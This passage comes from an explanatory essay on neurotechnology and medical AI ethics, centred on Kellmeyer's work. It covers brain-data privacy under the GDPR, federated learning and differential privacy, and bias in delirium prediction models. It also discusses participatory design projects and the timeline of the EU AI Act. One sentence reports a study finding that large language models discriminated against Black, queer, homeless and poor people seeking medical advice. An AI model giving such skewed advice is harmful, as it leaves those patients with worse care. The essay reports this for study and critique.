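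Kellmeyer became more cautious after 2017. In *Big Brain Data* he left neurorights to further legal research and instead proposed discussing "mens mea", the idea of one's own mind as a protected sanctuary. He also pointed out that defendants might want to use brain decoding as evidence in their favour. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that in August 2026 António Guterres recommended that states ban compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in the justice system. Under his recommendations, which do not bind governments, any other use there would require free and revocable consent. That could still let defendants offer brain decoding as evidence, although someone facing prison may not feel free to refuse it.

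The third position is that the category of health data is losing its meaning. Kellmeyer had good evidence for this in 2018, when he cited studies that inferred suicide risk from electronic health records and even from Facebook posts. If almost any data can reveal illness, the law should regulate how people use data, which Muñoz also recommends for brain data in The Transmitter. But rules about use are hard to enforce, because outsiders can see that a company sells EEG caps much more easily than they can see what it calculates on its servers. Limits on collection also still work if a company's new owner breaks the previous owner's promises.

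These arguments support using both kinds of rule. Limits on collecting and keeping raw brain recordings would protect against future methods of analysis, and limits on harmful inferences would apply whatever the source of the data.

### Brain data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already does something like this, though it never mentions brain data. It applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers a recording stored under a user's account but not truly anonymous data. Stricter rules apply to special categories, including genetic data, health data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may process these only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent, medical care, or research with suitable safeguards.

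A hospital's EEG recording is health data, but a recording from a meditation headset is harder to classify because it may reveal nothing about health until someone analyses it with the right model. TechEthos' *Policy Brief Neurotechnologies* (2023) therefore urged the EU to clarify the status of neural data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted special categories of data broadly in a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests. It held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, ordinary data from which a company infers an illness could be health data. This does much to protect inferences, but it also makes the category's boundary very uncertain, as expected under the third position.

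The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is working on guidelines for neural data, including a section on inferences and mental privacy. In a draft, it acknowledges that none of its existing instruments specifically addresses such data.

### The safeguards in "Big Brain Data"

Kellmeyer's 2018 proposals began with device security. He described a patient with locked-in syndrome, a severe paralysis, who spells out messages through a brain-computer interface. The system's log would contain both requests to adjust the bed and conversations with her husband about her fear of death. He asked whether the system should keep the log, and whether a judge could demand it if her husband and doctor later disagreed about her wishes for treatment. A hacker could steal the log, block the device until someone paid a ransom, or take control of a robotic prosthesis. Researchers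 had already hacked implanted heart defibrillators, in one case with equipment from an electronics shop.

He wanted legislators to require encryption on the device and during transfer, protection built into the hardware, and records of who had accessed the data. He also recommended federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings. The device sends only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them:

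w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here wᵢ stands for the weights from device i and nᵢ for the amount of data it used. The recordings never leave the devices, but attackers can sometimes work out details of the data from the weights. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise. Kellmeyer mentions it as a way of auditing and tracking data, but its purpose is to limit how much any one person's data can affect a published result. An analysis M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S,

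P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

These methods do little for group privacy. The company with the EEG caps could use both and still learn which pattern goes with depression, because that finding draws on thousands of users and hardly depends on any one of them.

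Kellmeyer's next safeguard was data literacy, a basic public understanding of what big data and machine learning can and cannot do. He combined it with clearer licence agreements, data sharing only if the user actively agrees, and a right to know who trained a system and on what data. The EBRAINS guide provides this kind of education, including practical advice to be wary of devices that promise to boost healthy children's performance. But Kellmeyer recognised that people also give up data because they want the service or fear being left out, and better information does not change those motives. Girardi was far better informed than most customers, but the free licence still gave him no access to his recordings.

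Kellmeyer proposed that democratically legitimate institutions classify all biomedical data by the risk of misuse and other harm to the person they come from. He also worried that technology companies might dominate the ethical debate by spending heavily on it, and he criticised the secrecy around the ethics board of the AI company DeepMind.

### From one framework to two new proposals

Kellmeyer later helped to extend these ideas into a broader framework, published in 2022 by Ienca, Fins and colleagues, in *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data*. Its 20 authors also include Yuste. They divide the task into four areas:

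- Binding regulation, meaning enforceable law such as the GDPR.
- Ethics and soft law, such as professional guidelines and international recommendations that no court can directly enforce.
- Responsible innovation, which deals with risks while developers are still designing a product.
- Human rights, which set limits for governments and laws.

The areas can compensate for each other's weaknesses, since companies can ignore guidelines, but guidelines are quicker to change than laws. The division leaves open which data deserve the most protection and what should happen when privacy conflicts with research.

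In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement titled *Governing neuro-AI*. The group argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow a goal. It wants to govern whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that collect and reuse brain data, because such systems could infer mental states and then influence them in a continuous loop. It acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed. Its five recommendations, which ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists, include protecting inferences from brain data under EU law and checking whether existing rules are adequate.

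Much of this agrees with Kellmeyer's view. In 2018 he imagined a headset that adjusts a person's social media feed to their brain activity until they can no longer tell which preferences are their own. Encryption would not help that person, because the system would be doing what its owner intended. The group goes further than he did by focusing regulation on the infrastructure itself and calling for European public-interest capacity to govern it. The weakness of such a broad approach is that, while a manufacturer can follow a specific rule about encryption, responsibility for an infrastructure may be spread across a dozen companies, which brings back the accountability gap.

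The other proposal, *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data*, appeared in the journal *Brain*. Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues argue that the burden of brain disorders creates a strong duty to share research data, and that protection should match the risk of each dataset. They classify risk as lower, medium or higher, depending on how sensitive the possible inferences are and how likely it is that someone could identify participants or link the data to a group that might suffer harm. Safeguards include restricted access, suitable forms of consent and rules on how others may use the data.

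This is close to the risk classification Kellmeyer asked for in 2018, and it takes group privacy into account. But he wanted to classify all biomedical data and wondered whether that included phone movements and social media posts. Hendriks and colleagues deal only with brain data that researchers share. Their scheme would help a university decide whether to publish its scans, but it was not designed for a company that keeps its customers' recordings to itself. Risk levels can also become outdated. Hendriks and colleagues base them on what science can realistically infer, and researchers using a model like BrainLM may be able to infer more from a scan next year than anyone could when the university released it. The university can then restrict access, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

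## Bias, patient participation and regulation

An AI system can keep everyone's data private and still serve some patients worse than others. Kellmeyer discussed this problem in 2019 under the heading of bias, a word with two meanings. In the social sense, bias is a systematic and unfair skew against a group. In statistics, it is the gap between the expected value of an estimate and the true value:

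bias = E[estimate] − true value

Statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. A blood pressure cuff that reads 5 points too high for everyone is statistically biased but treats nobody unfairly. A model could overstate every woman's stroke risk by 5 percentage points and understate every man's by 5. If half the patients are women, the errors cancel and the average estimate is correct, but some men may miss treatment they need.

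### How human bias enters a system

Kellmeyer first explains that people use mental shortcuts, such as judging by whatever information is readily at hand, which are often useful when time is short. When these shortcuts systematically skew decisions, they become cognitive biases, which can feed prejudice and discrimination across a society. People pass their biases on to software because they choose the training data, define the categories and label the examples. A network that learns from such data may reproduce or amplify the bias and spread it to every hospital that installs the software.

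Research on delirium shows the problems that labels alone can cause. In 2025, Schöler, Graf and colleagues reviewed 120 studies that developed prediction models in *Determining the ground truth for the prediction of delirium in adult patients*. They cite earlier findings that hospitals enter a diagnostic code for delirium in only 3% to 34% of the cases that warrant one. Yet 49 of the 120 studies took their labels entirely from routine care. A model trained on such labels learns to predict which patients staff will record as delirious rather than which patients have delirium. Nineteen of those 49 studies also excluded patients whom nobody had assessed, and staff are more likely to assess patients who already seem at risk.

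Poor records create a social bias if staff overlook cases in some groups more often than in others. A hospital might record 60 of every 100 cases among native speakers but only 30 of every 100 among patients who speak little of the local language. A model that reproduced these records perfectly would score 100% when tested against them but miss 40 of every 100 cases in the first group and 70 of every 100 in the second.

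The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. A program widely used in the United States selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

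Developers can improve on routine labels. In *Delirium Identification from Nursing Reports Using Large Language Models*, Graf, Ritzi and Schoeler (2025) trained a small language model on 851 nursing reports that two nursing scientists had labelled by hand. It classified about 90% of unseen reports correctly, compared with 80% for a keyword search. Nurses write a report every shift, so this method could catch delirium episodes between formal assessments. It cannot detect a case that no nurse described, and Graf and colleagues do not break down the accuracy by patient group.

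### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 patients develop delirium, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. A model finds 92% of the majority's cases (828) and 70% of the minority's (70). Its overall sensitivity is

(828 + 70) / 1,000 = 89.8%.

A hospital that sees only this figure may not realize that the model misses 30% of cases in the minority, compared with 8% in the majority. Minority patients make up a tenth of all cases but 30 of the 102 that the model misses.

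Developers also need enough minority patients to detect the gap. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 70% runs from about 60% to 78%. With only 10 cases, 7 of them found by the model, it would run from about 40% to 89%, too wide to show much about how well the model serves the group. Schöler and colleagues judged that 46 of their 120 studies had few patients with delirium, even counting all groups together.

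Bias can also affect the advice people receive. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a proposal for involving minority communities in AI design, cites Omar and colleagues (2025), who found that large language models discriminated against Black, queer, homeless and poor people who asked for medical advice. A hospital that checked only how many cases a model detects would not notice this.

### Why there is no easy fix

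Kellmeyer was pessimistic about both obvious remedies. Most attempts to train people out of their cognitive biases had produced no substantial improvement, let alone a lasting one. He also saw no straightforward way to correct the algorithms or the data. For statistical bias, he cites a classic paper on a trade-off:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A more flexible model usually has less bias but more variance, meaning that its estimates change more from one training sample to the next. This tradeoff is why developers cannot simply eliminate statistical bias, but it explains little about unfairness between groups.

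Reducing unfairness also involves a trade-off, between equal error rates and equally reliable alerts. Suppose a delirium model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, but 20% of one group and 10% of the other have delirium. An alert is then correct 69% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, by the formula for predictive value given earlier. If developers adjusted the model to make alerts equally reliable, its error rates would differ between the groups. More data will not settle which kind of equality matters more, so someone has to decide.

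Kellmeyer advised researchers and clinicians to be aware that AI systems may be biased and to make others aware of it. This advice is sensible but limited, because a nurse who knows that a model may be biased still cannot tell whether to distrust a low score for a particular patient. The 70% figure would help, and only the developers or the hospital can supply it.

### Participation and partaking

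In later work, Kellmeyer's remedy is to involve patients and staff while a system is still being developed. His 2024 chapter *Beyond participation* proposes "a community-led approach to value alignment of AI in medicine". Value alignment means making AI systems act in line with people's values. Heizmann and colleagues pursued the idea in 2025.

Heizmann and colleagues distinguish two German terms that people often use as synonyms in everyday speech. Participation (*Partizipation*) is active influence on decisions, while partaking (*Teilhabe*) is access to society's resources and structures. For example, a patient who can use a hospital's new app partakes in it, while a patient who helped decide what the app should do has participated. They argue that the two depend on each other. Without participation, developers tend to build for privileged groups, which leaves others with less access. People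 who have access but don't participate remain passive users of what others have designed.

To judge how much influence people really have, the paper adapts a ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969:

| Level | Influence of those affected | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No participation | None | Developers train and introduce an AI triage system without its users |
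| 2. Tokenistic participation | Developers ask for views but need not act on them | Patient surveys that have no effect on a clinical decision support system |
| 3. Co-determination | Users influence some aspects | Users help design the interface of a medical AI tool |
| 4. Partnership | Users decide as equals | Developers and nurses build an assistance system together |
| 5. Community-led | The community has extensive decision-making power | A community leads research on improving care with AI |

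The ladder makes it harder to pass off a survey as participation. But it measures only how much power people have, so a project high on the ladder could still produce an inaccurate model.

### Three projects

Heizmann and colleagues describe three projects they were involved in. One, KIPA, developed a system to prepare patients for radiological procedures. Patients would go through the information at home and ask a chatbot questions, while the system filled in the consent form in the background. The team interviewed potential users and asked them to think aloud as they tried a prototype. These users wanted plain language and explanations that did not rely on text alone.

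In its final report on the project, Universitätsklinikum Freiburg says that users found conventional consent forms overwhelming and thought KIPA could help. Radiologists and medical assistants expected better-prepared patients and fewer repeated questions. The researchers found that people tended to absorb information passively and defer to an authority, so they concluded that the system should supplement the consent discussion, not replace it. The benefits that users and staff described were expectations, not measured gains in patients' understanding.

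KIPA also shows how hard it is to sustain participation while technology changes. Late approval delayed the start by about five months, and then ChatGPT's arrival forced the partners to reconsider the technology and data protection. The team had planned to test KIPA in outpatient care but moved the evaluation to university hospitals, partly for lack of time. Universitätsmedizin Mainz, another partner, did integrate KIPA into a platform that patients can reach from outside the hospital.

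KIDELIR is developing a system to predict delirium, and nurses and doctors contribute through workshops and interviews. These staff wanted the system to reduce their workload, improve communication between professions and make responsibilities clear. They also worried that colleagues would defer to it as an "epistemic authority". A nurse who suspects delirium might then say nothing because the risk score is low. The University of Freiburg's *Hybrid AI System for Delirium Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a system that alerts nurses when a patient's risk passes a threshold and recommends preventive measures. The system was one of five finalists for a health prize in February 2026, but the university gives no performance results. Mount Sinai already uses a delirium model every day, which remains unusual. Only 1.7% of the studies that Schöler and colleagues reviewed had put their models into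 use in hospitals.

The PRIVETDIS project, which Kellmeyer coordinates, studies mental privacy and neurotechnology with people who have disabilities. The University of Zurich's *Mental privacy, neurotechnology and disability* explains that they face a greater risk of abuse, neglect or discrimination through neurotechnology. Disabled people help choose the research questions and interpret the results. According to ERA-NET NEURON's *PRIVETDIS*, the project was due to run from 2024 to 2027, with ethical, legal and social guidelines planned for the third year.

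Heizmann and colleagues do not place their projects on the ladder. KIPA seems closest to level 3, because hospitals and companies had chosen a digital consent system before interviewing users. PRIVETDIS comes closer to partnership, and none of the three appears to be community-led.

### Does participation reduce bias?

Heizmann and colleagues hope to have shown that participation can contribute substantially to reducing bias. They describe the projects and give reasons to expect this effect, but they do not measure bias in any system, with or without participation.

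They acknowledge that workshop volunteers are often highly motivated, highly educated and comfortable with technology, while older people, disabled people and those with little digital experience are less likely to take part. Such a group can steer developers towards its own needs, introducing a new bias. Participation also takes time and emotional effort, and projects rarely pay people properly for it. Those who most need to be included may drop out first. Long-term involvement is expensive, and nobody has a settled method for extending small workshops to large populations.

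The paper recommends seeking out underrepresented groups, paying participants, covering their childcare and travel costs, and making meetings accessible. It also suggests online workshops to reach more people. These could help people who cannot travel, but they may exclude those with little digital experience, whom developers already overlook.

Critics doubt that much of the participation in AI development gives people a real say. Drawing on earlier research, *AI From the Margins* describes much of it as "performative or instrumental", because developers often invite people only after deciding what problem to solve and how to measure success. It proposes starting with people's experiences of healthcare and letting them reject AI altogether. The researchers tried this approach in the Netherlands with 13 women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers. They held sessions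 in a neighbourhood community centre and made sure payments did not reduce participants' state benefits. Participants found the process substantive and wanted it to continue, but the researchers did not set out to test whether it leads to better AI.

*Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset* describes how the developers of PreA, a medical chatbot, designed it with patients, carers and health workers from 11 Chinese provinces. They had planned to train it on recorded consultations until a community health worker warned that this would "just teach it our old problems". They then tested the co-designed version against one trained on the recordings, using hundreds of virtual patients. Doctors who did not know which version they were judging preferred the co-designed one. In a randomised trial in hospitals, it shortened consultations by nearly 29% and improved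 patients' experience.

This is encouraging evidence that co-design can produce a useful tool, though it comes from the developers. It is weaker evidence that participation made the difference, because the rival version was trained on hurried consultations of uneven quality, and excluding those might have been enough to improve the results. The developers also give no results for separate patient groups. Shorter consultations could even hide a bias if the chatbot asked some patients too few questions.

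Patient participation is probably more useful for finding where to look for bias than for measuring it. Twenty patients in a workshop might point out that a delirium test relies on fluent German, but it takes hundreds of carefully checked cases to discover that a model detects 92% of cases in one group and 70% in another.

### Trust-mapping and audits

Heizmann and colleagues do propose a way to combine the two. Because reliability alone does not create trust, they want development to begin with "trust-mapping", workshops in which patients, nurses, doctors and others agree on the values that would make a system trustworthy. Developers then tailor explanations to what these people need to know and choose displays, such as risk heat maps, that show the model's limits. In further workshops, participants work through scenarios and agree on a shared responsibility model, which sets out who deals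 with malfunctions and how staff report problems. After that, mixed teams regularly audit usage, false alarms and measures of fairness, and publish the results.

The audits are the part most likely to reveal a gap like the one between 92% and 70%. To find it, auditors would have to examine a random sample of patients the model had not flagged, because otherwise they would overlook many of the cases it missed. They would also need to know each patient's group, which may mean collecting sensitive data about ethnicity or disability, so detecting discrimination can conflict with protecting privacy.

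The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Use a variety of participatory methods and suit them to the context.
2. Actively involve underrepresented groups and remove barriers to taking part.
3. Make clear who decides what, when, and with what goals.
4. Provide enough money and give participation a permanent place in hospitals and research institutions.
5. Continue ethical reflection and regulation throughout a system's life, including audits and quality checks.

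The fourth may matter most, because a hospital cannot keep auditing a model after the project money runs out. The paper does not say who should pay.

### From "perpetual ethics" to the AI Act

In 2019, Kellmeyer feared that discussion of AI might turn into "perpetual ethics", an endless debate among disciplines and interest groups with no route to democratically legitimate laws. His support for wider participation is in tension with this fear, since more participants can mean more debate. He also complained that the five largest technology companies were all too eager to join the discussion, or even take it over. He did not want academics and experts to dominate it either, and he urged researchers to counter this by talking to the public about their work.

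He called for basic ethics courses to become standard in every profession that develops neurotechnology. He also had doubts about training people out of bias, so these courses would probably do more good by teaching engineers to report results for each patient group than by trying to make them less prejudiced.

Kellmeyer also wanted the EU and international organisations such as UNESCO to develop rules that could adapt to new technology. UNESCO has since produced a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025), which Kellmeyer (2026) cited in slides for a German Ethics Council hearing in March.

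The EU went further and adopted its AI Act in May 2024. For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to use sufficiently representative data and check it for possible bias. It also requires human oversight that accounts for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, a problem close to what staff feared in KIDELIR. However, the Act does not require developers to involve patients. It mentions stakeholder participation in design only as something voluntary codes of conduct can promote.

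Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If an outside body has to assess the device under that law, the AI Act classifies its AI as high-risk, so the manufacturer has to comply with both laws. Heizmann and colleagues called for coordinated guidelines to avoid duplicate requirements without lowering safety standards. EU bodies issued joint guidance in June 2025, and manufacturers can combine much of the paperwork.

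The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in the second category, so the later date should apply to most of the systems Kellmeyer writes about. Emergency triage is an exception, because the Act lists it by use. Until then, medical device law requires clinical evidence that a product is safe and performs as intended, but it has no specific rules on bias in training data. The AI Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using a delirium model in 2030 that the Act never required anyone to check for bias.
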